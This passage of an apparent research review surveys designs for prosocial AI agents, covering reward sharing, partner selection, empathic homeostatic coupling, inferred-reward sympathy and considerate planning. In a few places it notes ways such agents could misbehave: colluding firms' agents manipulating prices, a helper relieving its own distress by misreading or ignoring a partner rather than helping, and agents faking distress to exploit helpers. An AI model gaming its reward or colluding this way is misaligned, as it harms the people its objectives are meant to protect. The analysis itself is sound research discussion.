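The final weights differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two v values ended up close to zero, so an agent simply found it rewarding when others were rewarded. In Harvest, both v values were large, with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents needed a more complicated preference there to stop others from overpicking. Two terms with opposite signs could, for example, make others' apples rewarding up to a point and unpleasant beyond it.

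The weights inside S₁ and S₂ were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Players' companions changed at random from game to game, so a network that treated them differently from one another would have had little advantage.

Shared reward networks that used past rewards (retrospective) scored higher and were more stable than those that used expected rewards (prospective), though the prospective ones still beat agents without reward networks. An agent predicts its rewards poorly until it has learned the game, but its count of apples already eaten is accurate from the start. Prospective agents also fined one another more in Harvest and divided the apples less equally.

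Equality in Cleanup was unstable and generally lower than in Harvest, even among groups that collected many apples.

The evidence is limited because every agent had perfect information about the others' rewards. The error bars show variation among agents in a population, so they give little indication of whether the same preferences would evolve in another run. The experiment also depended on someone to organise the population, either by matching the players or by giving them the same reward network.

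### Finding other helpers without a matchmaker

Assortative matching needs an honest signal of cooperativeness. Biologists call a gene a greenbeard if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the same mark. An agent that displays the mark but doesn't help can exploit the rest. Even without deception, a bad picker could be mistaken for a considerate one under the measure used in Harvest, since both score below average. Wang and colleagues developed the shared networks partly because honest signals are rarely available, and suggested that later work study noisy signals and deception.

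Agents may do some of the matching themselves. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) prove in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* that letting agents choose partners by certain simple rules promotes cooperation among self-interested policy-gradient learners. Partner choice changes which opponents an agent meets, and so which behaviour brings it more reward. The proof gives a mathematical basis to a result that had come mostly from simulations.

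Helpers can also end up together just by staying where they were born. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, placed up to 2,500 agents on a grid where they had to eat plants to stay alive. The agents had no score to maximise and did not learn during their lifetimes. An agent with enough energy could reproduce, and its offspring inherited its neural network with small random changes. Agents could also feed a neighbour by transferring one plant's worth of their own energy.

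The researchers made life harder for infants, for example by slowing them down or giving them less energy from each plant. Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, in runs where being fed was linked to a larger increase in an infant's lifespan. That link may overstate the benefit of feeding, because an infant that lives longer also has more chances to be fed.

A further test separated the effect of recognising offspring from the effect of living near them. Agents could normally see which neighbours were their own offspring. Hiding this information weakened the pattern, but placing newborns at random on the grid weakened it considerably more. Rosseau and colleagues found a related effect in learners whose reward weighted others by genetic similarity but who could not tell partners apart. These learners cooperated more when fewer links connected communities with different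 genes.

### Selection among language-model agents

People can also select and copy language-model agents by keeping the instructions of those that do well. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations.

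Selection acted on individual wealth, yet cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in all five with GPT-4o. Donors could see how a recipient had recently treated others, so they could give more to generous agents. This creates assortment, meaning that helpers receive more help, even when they are no more likely to be paired with each other. Claude agents cooperated less when they saw a shorter history, which supports this explanation.

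The three successful Claude runs started with average donations of 50% or more, and the two unsuccessful ones started slightly lower. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they had learned from. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias could have increased cooperation even without selection.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to check whether selection caused a change in a population. Their agents did arithmetic instead of helping one another, and differed only in their instructions. The researchers replaced agents that went bankrupt with agents that had rewritten copies of successful instructions. In a comparison group, they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy in that group still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but a study without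 the comparison group could easily have attributed such a rise to selection.

The market experiment also suggests how helping might disappear by accident. When agents paid for each unit of text they produced but lost nothing for wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The instructions that saved text also produced more mistakes, though nobody had selected against accuracy. Selection for cheap or fast agents could remove costly help in the same way.

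Group size also affects cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on three recent models played three social dilemmas, and large groups became mostly selfish in all three. With groups of four, group selection partly restored cooperation in two of the games. This may be because small groups vary more by chance. If half the population cooperates, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of cooperators, and selection between groups can favour those groups, whereas random groups of 64 all have roughly the same mix.

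Selection for a group's success can also favour cooperation that harms outsiders. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that represent rival firms and collude to manipulate prices.

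## Sharing food: agents that register another's need as their own

In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' simulation, agents fed their offspring because evolution had favoured parents that did. An agent that learns during its own lifetime needs another reason to give food away. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, based one on how people and other social animals react to suffering. Seeing another in distress often distresses the observer, which can lead it to help even when helping requires a sacrifice.

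### A reward for staying in balance

Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal state, such as its energy, within a range compatible with life. A homeostatic agent has a set point for each internal variable, which is the level it should stay near. Its drive measures how far it is from that level, and it earns reward by reducing the drive:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

The constant β only scales the reward. In one of Yoshida and Man's tasks, the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1 to energy. If an agent at −0.5 eats, its drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which earns it 9 points. An agent at −0.1 earns only 1 point from the same meal, because its drive falls from 0.01 to 0. A hungrier agent therefore gets a larger reward for eating, without any separate rule about need.

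### One agent has the food

The researchers based their simplest task on experiments with capuchin monkeys. When a mesh separated two monkeys and only one could reach food, that monkey would share it. In the simulation, an agent called the Possessor chooses at every step between eating and passing food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself.

Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The episode lasts at most 2,000 steps and ends early if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Eating guarantees that the Possessor's energy will be high, while passing leaves it exposed to the 10% risk. A Possessor that tracks only its own energy therefore does best by always eating.

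Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor 20 times in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive affects its reward | Learned to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, they coupled the agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

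total drive = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

Only coupled Possessors kept both agents alive for long, because coupling gave them a reason to help. Those that could not see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. Seeing the Partner's energy let them pass food more selectively, when that energy was low, and waste less of it.

### What the comparison can show

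The reward is a difference between two drives, so it splits into the Possessor's own homeostatic reward plus 0.5 times the Partner's. Coupling is therefore the usual weight on others, λ, set to 0.5 and applied to bodily need. In the cognitive condition λ is 0, so the Possessor has more information but still gains no reward from using it to help.

The result also depends on how the task rewards survival. The episode ends if the Partner starves, but a selfish, well-fed Possessor has no reason to prevent this, because a homeostatic agent is rewarded for moving towards its set point and not for staying there. If the Possessor had received a point for every step it survived, it might have learned to feed the Partner without any coupling.

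*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from concern in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In active inference, an agent updates its beliefs and chooses actions by minimising a quantity called free energy. Here that mostly means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, with a bonus for learning about the partner. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

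Agents that ignored their partner's payoff never settled into cooperation, even when they learned to predict what the partner would do. When both agents could make these predictions and also gave a weight of 0.6 to the partner's payoff and 0.4 to their own (λ = 1.5), both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But when paired with a selfish partner, such an agent kept cooperating and earned about 5 points less than its partner in each round.

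An agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points so that the other gains 3, which is worthwhile only if λ, the weight it puts on the other's payoff, exceeds 2/3. When the other defects, cooperating means giving up only 1 point so that the other gains 4, so a λ above 1/4 is enough. An agent with enough concern to cooperate with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a defector, however well it predicts the other's move.

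Prediction did increase cooperation when the partner could reciprocate. Albarracin and colleagues paired agents that gave the partner's payoff a weight of 0.3 (λ of about 0.43) with a partner that copied their previous move. Agents that considered only the current round cooperated 47% of the time, while those that planned two rounds ahead cooperated 95% of the time.

### How strong the coupling must be

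Yoshida and Man never varied the coupling weight of 0.5, but we can roughly estimate its effect from the rule λ > c/b. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, and we consider only the next step, passing the food gives the Possessor a 10% chance of a drop in energy and is certain to restore the Partner's, so a weight just over 0.1 is enough. When both are low, the food is worth the same to each, so the Possessor would need a weight above 1 to give it away. At 0.5, the Possessor should therefore feed itself first and then the Partner.

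Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, did vary the weight, using a hand-built agent that plans ahead instead of learning. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and one item of food, while its partner starts at 0.20. It switches from eating the food to passing it when the weight reaches about 0.91. Passing the food leaves the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

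The helper loses as much energy as the partner gains, so on energy alone the weight would have to exceed 1 for the agent to pass food. The agent starts passing at a slightly lower weight because its score also includes a measure of arousal, which favours passing. The formula adds the partner's shortfall, multiplied by the weight, to the agent's own shortfall, so the effect is much like that of λ, although Sanyal stresses that the score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare.

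In a second task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. When staying alive used little energy, the agent helped at every tested weight on its partner's need, from 0.25 to 1. When staying alive used more energy, it never helped, because a higher weight could not make up for the lack of energy and time. In the cases where it did help, the agent lost much more energy at the largest weight.

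Sanyal then cut the coupling while leaving the planner and the available actions unchanged, and the agent stopped helping. It also stopped when the coupling received the wrong energy reading for the partner. Because the system is deterministic, these results are exact. But they apply only to this design, where the coupling is the only way information about the partner can affect the agent's decisions.

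### Longer errands and rescues

Yoshida and Man also tested food-sharing in larger worlds. In the first, the Partner is stuck at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other. Each delivery takes about ten steps and replaces the energy the Partner uses in about 33 steps. The Possessor learned to make these trips only when its drive included the Partner's. If it couldn't see the Partner's energy, it timed its deliveries poorly. Overfeeding also increases the drive, because it pushes energy above the set point.

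In the second world, both agents move around an open field, and either can collect, eat or hand over food. An agent cannot move if its energy falls below −0.7, which random accidents sometimes cause. It then dies after about 300 steps unless the other agent brings it food. Coupled agents learned to bring this food, but uncoupled agents did not, even though either of them might later need the same help.

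### Reading need from a display

In the simulation so far, the Possessor was given the Partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced this with a display closer to a facial expression: a fixed neural network turns each agent's energy into five numbers that the other agent can see. The Possessor can observe both its own energy and its own display, so it learns a decoder that estimates energy from a display. It then uses the decoder on the Partner's display and adds half of the Partner's estimated drive to its own.

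This method depends on both agents having similar bodies. If the same display meant "hungry" in one agent and "full" in the other, the Possessor would feed a partner that had just eaten. The researchers avoided this problem by giving both agents the same display network. A warehouse robot and a person lack this similarity, so the robot could not learn what a tired person looks like from its own battery readings.

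The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the five-square world, averaged over 20 runs. An unfed Partner that starts at its set point lasts about 333 steps.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's display, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Sees the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupling, and sees the display | 2,625 | 1,125 |
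| Coupling, and sees the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The Partner evidently starved without coupling. With coupling, a trained decoder more than doubled survival when the Possessor also saw the display or the decoded energy. The benefit of coupling alone is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

Yoshida and Man did not expect untrained decoders to work at all. Some may have worked because even a random decoder's output changes with the Partner's energy, so some will happen to reward feeding the Partner. Results with untrained decoders varied widely, which fits this explanation.

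Animals may also respond less to distress in animals of an unfamiliar kind. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* reports experiments in which a free rat could open a container to release a trapped one. Of 47 rats, 33 learned to free a rat of a familiar strain, but only 5 of 24 learned to free one of an unfamiliar strain. The trapped rats' alarm calls did not differ between strains, so a difference in distress probably doesn't explain the result.

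### Interrupting a task to rescue someone

A food-sharing agent only has to stay fed, but the agent in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has a separate task that helping would interrupt. Agent A earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 point per step. While A is on its way, agent B may run into danger and turn from green to red. A can turn B green again by going to a second location, but this makes its own trip longer.

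A first learns to associate red with its own experience of danger. In its neural network, the units that represent negative emotion become linked to those that respond to red. When B turns red, the same emotion units fire and lower a simulated dopamine signal. The signal recovers when B turns green, and A receives that recovery as reward on top of its task score.

Zhao and colleagues varied A's empathy by suppressing some of its emotion units. At 95% of normal firing, A helped in every episode after training. At 70% it helped in five to nine of every ten episodes, and at 45% in three to six. At 20% or below it went straight to its own goal. Agents with moderate empathy helped mainly when the rescue point was close, as expected from the rule λ > c/b, while highly empathic agents helped at any distance.

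They also compared their design with others in a game where three agents could clear ten snowdrifts. Each cleared drift gave every agent 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. Their highly empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts, compared with 6.7 for agents that shared their rewards and 4.3 for ordinary Q-learners. However, with empathy turned off, agents of the new design cleared only 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the Q-learners. The designs therefore differed in more than empathy, so the comparison does not show that shared emotion works better than shared reward.

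In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that rescues others without sharing their distress. They based its task on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, but if it enters one, it is stuck until the episode ends.

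The agent learns from this experience to estimate how valuable different situations would be under many randomly generated goals. It then applies these estimates to the trapped agent's situation and receives extra reward for actions that improve it. A separate penalty discourages needless damage, such as smashing an empty vat.

When saving the other agent required a detour, an agent with the empathy reward did so in 99.8% of episodes, while a purely selfish agent, trained only on its own task, never did. But when the occupied vat stood on the shortest route, the selfish agent also freed the other agent in 98.7% of episodes, because it smashed through the vat. A high rescue rate is therefore evidence of concern only if helping takes the agent out of its way. Even the detours lowered the agent's score by only a few hundredths of a point, so this experiment provides little evidence about larger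 sacrifices.

### Is it altruism to relieve your own distress?

An agent that helps in order to reduce its own drive may seem to be acting in its own interest. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) sets out the psychologist Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that people's concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare, not just a means to the helper's own relief.

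The helper loses something whether it wants to feed its partner or to relieve its own distress. Sanyal's agent ends up with less energy, just as the soldier on the grenade loses his life, whatever he most desired. But the goal matters if walking away is an easier way to get relief. An agent that wants to stop feeling distress might then leave, while one that wants its partner to be fed has no reason to.

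None of these experiments directly tested whether an agent would walk away if leaving brought relief. Whether leaving would bring relief depends on what the reward measures. In Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the simulation calculates the reward from the Partner's actual energy, so a Possessor that leaves still loses reward as the Partner starves. In that respect, the reward is aimed at the Partner's welfare, even though the formula treats that welfare as part of the Possessor's own drive.

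If the reward instead depends on what the agent perceives, the agent can relieve its distress without helping. Zhao and colleagues argue that A's distress ends only when it helps B, but this is true only because their task gives A no other way to end it. If A could paint B green, or turn so that B was out of sight, its emotion units would also stop firing. In the snowdrift game, agents with full empathy cleared 6.8 drifts instead of 8.5 when they could see only the nearest squares. The researchers attribute the drop to agents losing sight of one another, but the result does not show that they looked away on purpose.

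Even when the reward is based on the partner's true state, a designer has to make sure that the partner's death does not count as an improvement. In the five-square world, the Possessor loses 50 points when the Partner goes from its set point to starvation, and the loss stands because the episode then ends. If the episode continued and the dead Partner's drive no longer counted, the total drive would suddenly fall and the Possessor would gain 50 points, as if the Partner's need had been relieved.

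The decoder could also suppress the signal. Yoshida and Man trained it separately to estimate the Possessor's own energy correctly, so the Possessor's reward did not directly train it to read every display as comfortable. If a designer trained the decoder and the policy together on the same reward, the Possessor could more easily learn to misread a hungry partner as comfortable than to feed it.

Other agents can also exploit a helper that responds to displays of distress. When Zhao and colleagues let B fake distress half the time, A answered 63 false alarms alongside 124 real ones and reached its own goal in only four of ten trials. The researchers then made A also consider whether B's surroundings were dangerous. After this change, A ignored every false alarm and reached its goal in all ten trials, although Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that better deception would be harder to counter.

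Rats may help less when their distress is muted. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) gave rats midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, before they met a trapped cagemate. These rats freed the cagemate less often than untreated rats did, but they still opened the same kind of container to get chocolate, so the drug had not left them unable to open the door. It may, however, have reduced their interest in other rats as well as their distress.

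The researchers also measured stress hormones in another group of rats while a cagemate was trapped and the door was taped shut. But when those rats could later open the door, the ones that had shown the strongest stress response helped least.

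## Helping when the other's reward is unknown

Yoshida and Man's agents could estimate a partner's hunger from a display because both had the same kind of body. In most of the other designs so far, the agent reads the other agent's reward directly from the simulation, which no agent can do with a person or a stranger's AI.

A helper that doesn't know another agent's reward needs a substitute for it. The helper can infer the other agent's goals from its behaviour, or assume that the other agent gains from whatever would earn the helper a reward in the same position. It can also try to give the other agent more options without guessing its goal, or support several possible goals, weighting each by how likely it is.

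### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a lot of a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. For example, if a robot keeps driving past nearby parcels to fetch distant ones, the distant parcels are probably worth more to it.

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this method to build a helper that has its own task but also takes account of another agent. The other agent follows a fixed policy. The helper observes its situation and actions, but not its reward, and estimates the reward in two steps:

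1. A neural network learns to predict the other agent's next action by giving each possible action a score. The method treats these scores as estimates of the return from each action.
2. A return consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next situation, so subtracting the second part leaves the reward.

If the chosen action has a score of 9, the best action in the next situation has a score of 8, and the discount factor is 0.9, the inferred reward is 9 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8. The method uses many such estimates to work out how much each kind of event, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, is worth to the other agent.

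These values are on a different scale from the helper's own rewards, so the researchers rescale them until their absolute values add up to the same total as those of the helper's rewards. This makes the two sets comparable but also gives an agent with mild preferences as much influence as one with urgent needs.

### A degree of selfishness that changes

The helper then learns from a mixture of the two rewards:

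total reward = β × own reward + (1 − β) × other's inferred reward

Here β is the degree of selfishness. At 1 the helper considers only itself, and at 0 only the other. Instead of fixing β in advance, Senadeera and colleagues calculate it for each situation and action:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

ρ = (other's prospects − own prospects) / largest gap after any available action

An agent's prospects are the best return it can expect after the helper has acted. If the other agent's prospects are much better than the helper's, ρ is close to 1 and the helper becomes more selfish; if they are much worse, ρ is close to −1 and the helper becomes more generous. The constant c controls how strongly β responds.

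The mixture gives the same incentives as placing a weight of λ = (1 − β)/β on others, which simplifies to λ = e^(−cρ). At the recommended setting of c = 1, λ should therefore stay between about 0.37 and 2.7. λ is 1 when both agents have the same prospects.

In one test, a closed door kept the other agent from its pellets. Only the helper could open the door, and it lost 1 point by doing so. Suppose the helper can expect 20 more points whether or not it opens the door, while the other agent can expect 2 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut. If the helper opens the door, the gap is 2 − 20 = −18. The largest gap, ignoring sign, is 20, so ρ is −18/20 = −0.9 and β is 0.29.

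The expected returns in this example are made up, but 0.29 is also the value of β that the experiment produced for opening the door. The inferred value of that event to the other agent was 10.8 points. Leaving aside the small penalties for each move, opening the door changes the helper's total reward by:

0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8 ≈ 7.4

A selfish agent counts only the loss of 1 point and leaves the door shut. The sympathetic agent learned to open the door and still finished its own task.

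The helper opened the door less often in a second layout, where only one of the other agent's pellets was behind it. The inferred value of an open door in this layout was −2.3, even though the other agent needed the door open to finish. Senadeera and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the other agent could be far away when the door opened. The method also inferred that the other agent disliked the helper eating the helper's own pellets, although the other agent's only goal was to eat its own. As c increased, this apparent dislike counted for more and the helper finished its own task less often.

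The researchers also trained a sympathetic Pacman in a game where it loses 500 points if the ghost catches it, but can gain 50 points by harming the ghost after eating a special pellet. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn than switching between fleeing and attacking. If so, this version of the game is a poor test of sacrifice.

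β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. This difference is useful because the ghost's inferred reward included a positive value for killing Pacman, and a sympathetic agent should give that wish little weight. But β could not have exceeded 0.73 at c = 1 if the agent had accurately predicted the results of its possible actions, so it evidently underestimated the largest gap.

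Some fixed values of β also worked well in Pacman. The changing weight saves designers from having to find the right value beforehand, though they still have to choose c. The method assumes that the same kinds of events matter to both agents, even if the agents value those events differently.

### When the observed agent is already helping someone

Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong reward for an agent that is itself generous. Suppose robot A keeps pressing the switch for B's gate. A may value B's parcels, or its owner may reward it for pressing switches. A helper that wrongly assumes the second explanation might try to help A by giving it more switches to press.

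Villin and Dimitrakakis tell the two explanations apart by observing the same agents in different groups. Suppose A now works with robot C, which has no parcels behind its gate. If A still presses C's switch, A probably gets a reward for pressing. If A stops, it was probably pressing for B's benefit.

Their model gives each agent an intrinsic reward, which comes from its own task, and an altruism level λ. They prove that observing each agent in two groups is enough to recover λ exactly, provided its partners change the effects of its actions in sufficiently different ways. The intrinsic rewards can then be recovered up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Both groups are necessary because a wrong λ combined with wrong intrinsic rewards can fit one group but not both.

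The proof assumes that the observer knows the agents' policies exactly. When the observer has only recorded actions, Villin and Dimitrakakis first estimate which policies could have produced them, then look for intrinsic rewards and altruism levels that would make those policies nearly optimal.

In tests on randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, the best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when given recordings of four different groups, on a scale where random guessing has an error of 1. With the same number of recordings from only one group, the error was 0.352.

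In a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One earned points for cooking, one for delivering meals and one for both. All three had altruism levels between −0.25 and 0, so they were selfish or slightly hostile. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI that could give its partner's inferred reward any weight.

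With recordings from all three pairs, the AI behaved almost like one given the true rewards, even at high levels of altruism that none of the chefs had shown. An earlier inference method called MAMQL gave much worse results. With MAMQL, raising the AI's λ did not improve its partner's results and sometimes lowered them, because the AI was giving more weight to a wrong estimate of what its partner wanted.

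The chefs behaved as the model assumes, including being equally altruistic towards everyone. People often treat friends and strangers differently, so an observer could mistake A's friendship with B for a change in what A itself wants.

### Using one's own reward as a guide

Mohamed and colleagues avoid inferring other agents' goals. In their Cleanup experiment, the agents that shared the cleaning evenly never saw one another's rewards. Each learned to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, then applied the same model to the other agents. If eating an apple gave it 1 point, it assumed that another agent also gained 1 point from eating one.

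The researchers call this method self-reference. It estimates another agent's reward from what happened to that agent, not from why it acted, so it works even when the other agent acts badly. An agent that reaches an apple by accident gets the same estimated reward as one that planned to eat it. But training requires the other agents' observations and actions, which competing companies may not want to share.

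An agent can add these estimates to its reward, or leave its reward unchanged and use them to decide which of its actions to reinforce. The second version builds on the advantage, which measures how much better things went after an action than the agent expected. When the agent simply cares about the others' average result, its policy update uses:

strength of update = own advantage + α × average of the others' estimated advantages

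If an agent takes the last apples from a patch, its neighbours' estimated prospects fall, so the action gets less credit and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

In a five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents had to pull the lever together, losing 1 point each, so that the other two could gain 10 each. The best possible total was therefore 17. Ordinary learners scored about zero. Agents that added the estimates to an inequity-averse reward reached 17. Those that changed the update averaged 15.7, but failed completely in a version with 12 agents. Averaging over more agents reduces the weight of the effect on each one.

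An agent also can't recognise a reward it has never received. If nobody pulls the lever, nobody leaves, so the agents have no experience of what leaving is worth. Mohamed and colleagues partly solved this with a look-ahead, which estimates how valuable the other agent's position would be for the agent itself. In Cleanup, a full-time cleaner could instead lose the ability to recognise that apples are rewarding, so each agent keeps training on stored examples of its own past rewards.

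The look-ahead worked poorly when agents saw only the area around them. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents earned nothing under this condition. They estimated one another's immediate rewards accurately but not one another's future prospects, because another agent's surroundings could differ from anything they had learned to evaluate. Giving agents the true rewards did not help while they also used the look-ahead. Agents in the version that changed the policy update kept cooperating.

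The main weakness of self-reference is that others may want different things. To test this, the researchers gave two of the five Cleanup agents 2 points per apple instead of 1. Self-referenced agents could not detect the difference, but their poorest member still did better than the poorest member of comparable groups that saw the true rewards. When agents valued the others' average reward, the poorest received 101 points with self-reference and 1 point with true rewards.

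This result offers limited reassurance, because even the agents that saw the true rewards did not leave more apples for those that valued them more. The agents that could not see the rewards therefore had little to get wrong. The experiment also varied only how much an apple was worth, so it did not test agents that value different things. If a robot earns points only for parcels, its model has no basis for valuing a person's rest or conversation.

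### Giving the other more choices

A helper can also try to be useful without deciding what the other agent wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues train a helper to increase the choices of the other agent, the leader, in the hope that more choices will let it achieve its own goals. In their grid world, the helper can stand on a switch to let the leader through a door, whether the leader wants the apple or something else on the far side.

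The paper defines three measures of choice:

| Measure | What it measures | What the helper needs to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete choice | The number of different states the leader can reach in n steps | Which states are reachable |
| Entropic choice | How varied the leader's likely states are in n steps | How likely the leader is to reach each state |
| Immediate choice | How varied the leader's next action is likely to be | The leader's policy |

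The last two use entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. If the leader is equally likely to move in any of four directions, its immediate choice is 2 bits. If the helper blocks one direction and the other three remain equally likely, the leader's immediate choice falls to about 1.6 bits.

Immediate choice is the easiest to calculate in a large environment, but it measures how undecided the leader is rather than how many options it has. A leader that always walks straight towards an apple has an immediate choice of zero, even if every direction is open. Discrete choice avoids this problem because it counts reachable states whether or not the leader is likely to visit them.

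Besides the grid world, the researchers used a foraging game and a game of Tag, in which the helper could protect the leader from pursuers. In each, the leader's success depended on help. Helpers that learned only to increase the leader's choices performed about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. One possible reason is that the helper gets feedback on the leader's choices at every step, whereas apples and captures are infrequent.

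The helper sometimes blocked a corridor or left a door shut. Counting the squares the leader can reach can lead to both mistakes. Suppose the leader can reach 20 squares from an open hall but only six from a dead-end corridor that contains an apple. The helper then scores higher by keeping the leader in the hall. The helper may also leave a door shut because it doesn't look far enough ahead. If the leader is four steps from the door and the helper looks only three steps ahead, opening the door adds no squares to the count.

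The number of options is therefore only a rough guide to their value. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar objection to empowerment, a related measure of how much control a person has over their surroundings. The measure may count control over things the person doesn't care about.

### Leaving the environment fit for others

The considerate agent that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose has its own task, and it finishes before the others begin. Its consideration affects the state in which it leaves the environment. At every step except the last, it receives only its own reward, multiplied by α₁. On reaching the final state, it also receives credit for what others can expect from that state:

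final reward = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(final state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, α₂ plays the same role as λ. The function F combines a list of possible value functions, each giving the return an agent could expect from a given state. The list can represent several agents, or several guesses about what one agent wants.

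The researchers define F in three ways. The first is the average of the expected returns, weighted by how likely each value function is. The second is the lowest expected return, which protects against the worst case. The third is also a weighted average, but it replaces each return with the return from the initial state if that is lower. The agent then loses reward for making things worse but gains nothing for making them better.

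In a kitchen test, an agent lost 1 point for every step it took. The table compares three agents. In each entry, the number before the slash counts extra steps for the first agent, and the number after it counts extra steps for the next agent. The middle agent considers future tasks but assumes it will do them itself.

| Task | Own task only | Considers its own future tasks | Considers the next agent |
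|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0 / impossible | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Peanuts | 0 / impossible | 1 / impossible | 2 / 0 |
| Salt | 0 / impossible | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Cookies | 0 / 0 | 1 / −2 | 1 / −2 |

In the peanut task, the middle agent has no allergy, so it cleans the kitchen but doesn't disinfect it. The next agent is allergic, so it can't cook. In the salt task, the middle agent is tall and puts the shaker on a high shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to reach it. An agent that judges another's needs by its own can be expected to make such mistakes.

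The considerate agent gave up only one or two steps in each task. In the cookie task, it spent one step turning on the oven, which saved the next agent two steps.

A larger caring coefficient, α₂, can lead an agent to give up more reward than the other agent gains. In a workshop test, agents needed a shared key to get into a factory. When α₂ was small, the first agent put the key back on its way out, which reduced its own reward very little and helped the second agent a great deal. As α₂ increased, the first agent began carrying extra materials for the second. This reduced the first agent's reward by more than it raised the second's, so their average reward fell.

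In another test, the shortest path crossed a neighbour's garden, and the neighbour lost 20 points each time someone crossed it. When the agent gave no weight to the neighbour's reward, it walked through the garden. With a weight of 1, it went around. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence. If the fence prevents only one later trespass, building it is justified only when the weight exceeds 50/20, or 2.5. Helping the neighbour also harmed a third agent, because the fence forced it to take a longer route.

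Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that protects agency, or what others are able to do. It replaces F with the probability that the next agent will be able to start its task. In their test, five agents might later need the key to a mail room, but some could not enter every room where the first agent might leave it. With α₂ = 1, the first agent left the key in the nearest room, where two of the five could get it. With α₂ = 5, it walked further and left the key where four could get it. It went to the common area, which all five could enter, only with α₂ = 25. Including the fifth agent raised the probability from 0.8 to 1, which at this setting was worth up to 0.2 × 25 = 5 extra steps.

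Because the agent receives credit for others only when it finishes, it may learn never to finish if the others' expected returns are negative. The researchers prove that this does not happen with the weighted average if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and the agent can finish. Without these conditions, the designer has to check for the problem.

The method can represent uncertainty about what others want, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty. In most of the experiments, the researchers gave the agent the correct value function. In practice, a designer would have to supply the possible goals and their probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that errors in these could lead the agent to do harm.

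### When the recipient is a person

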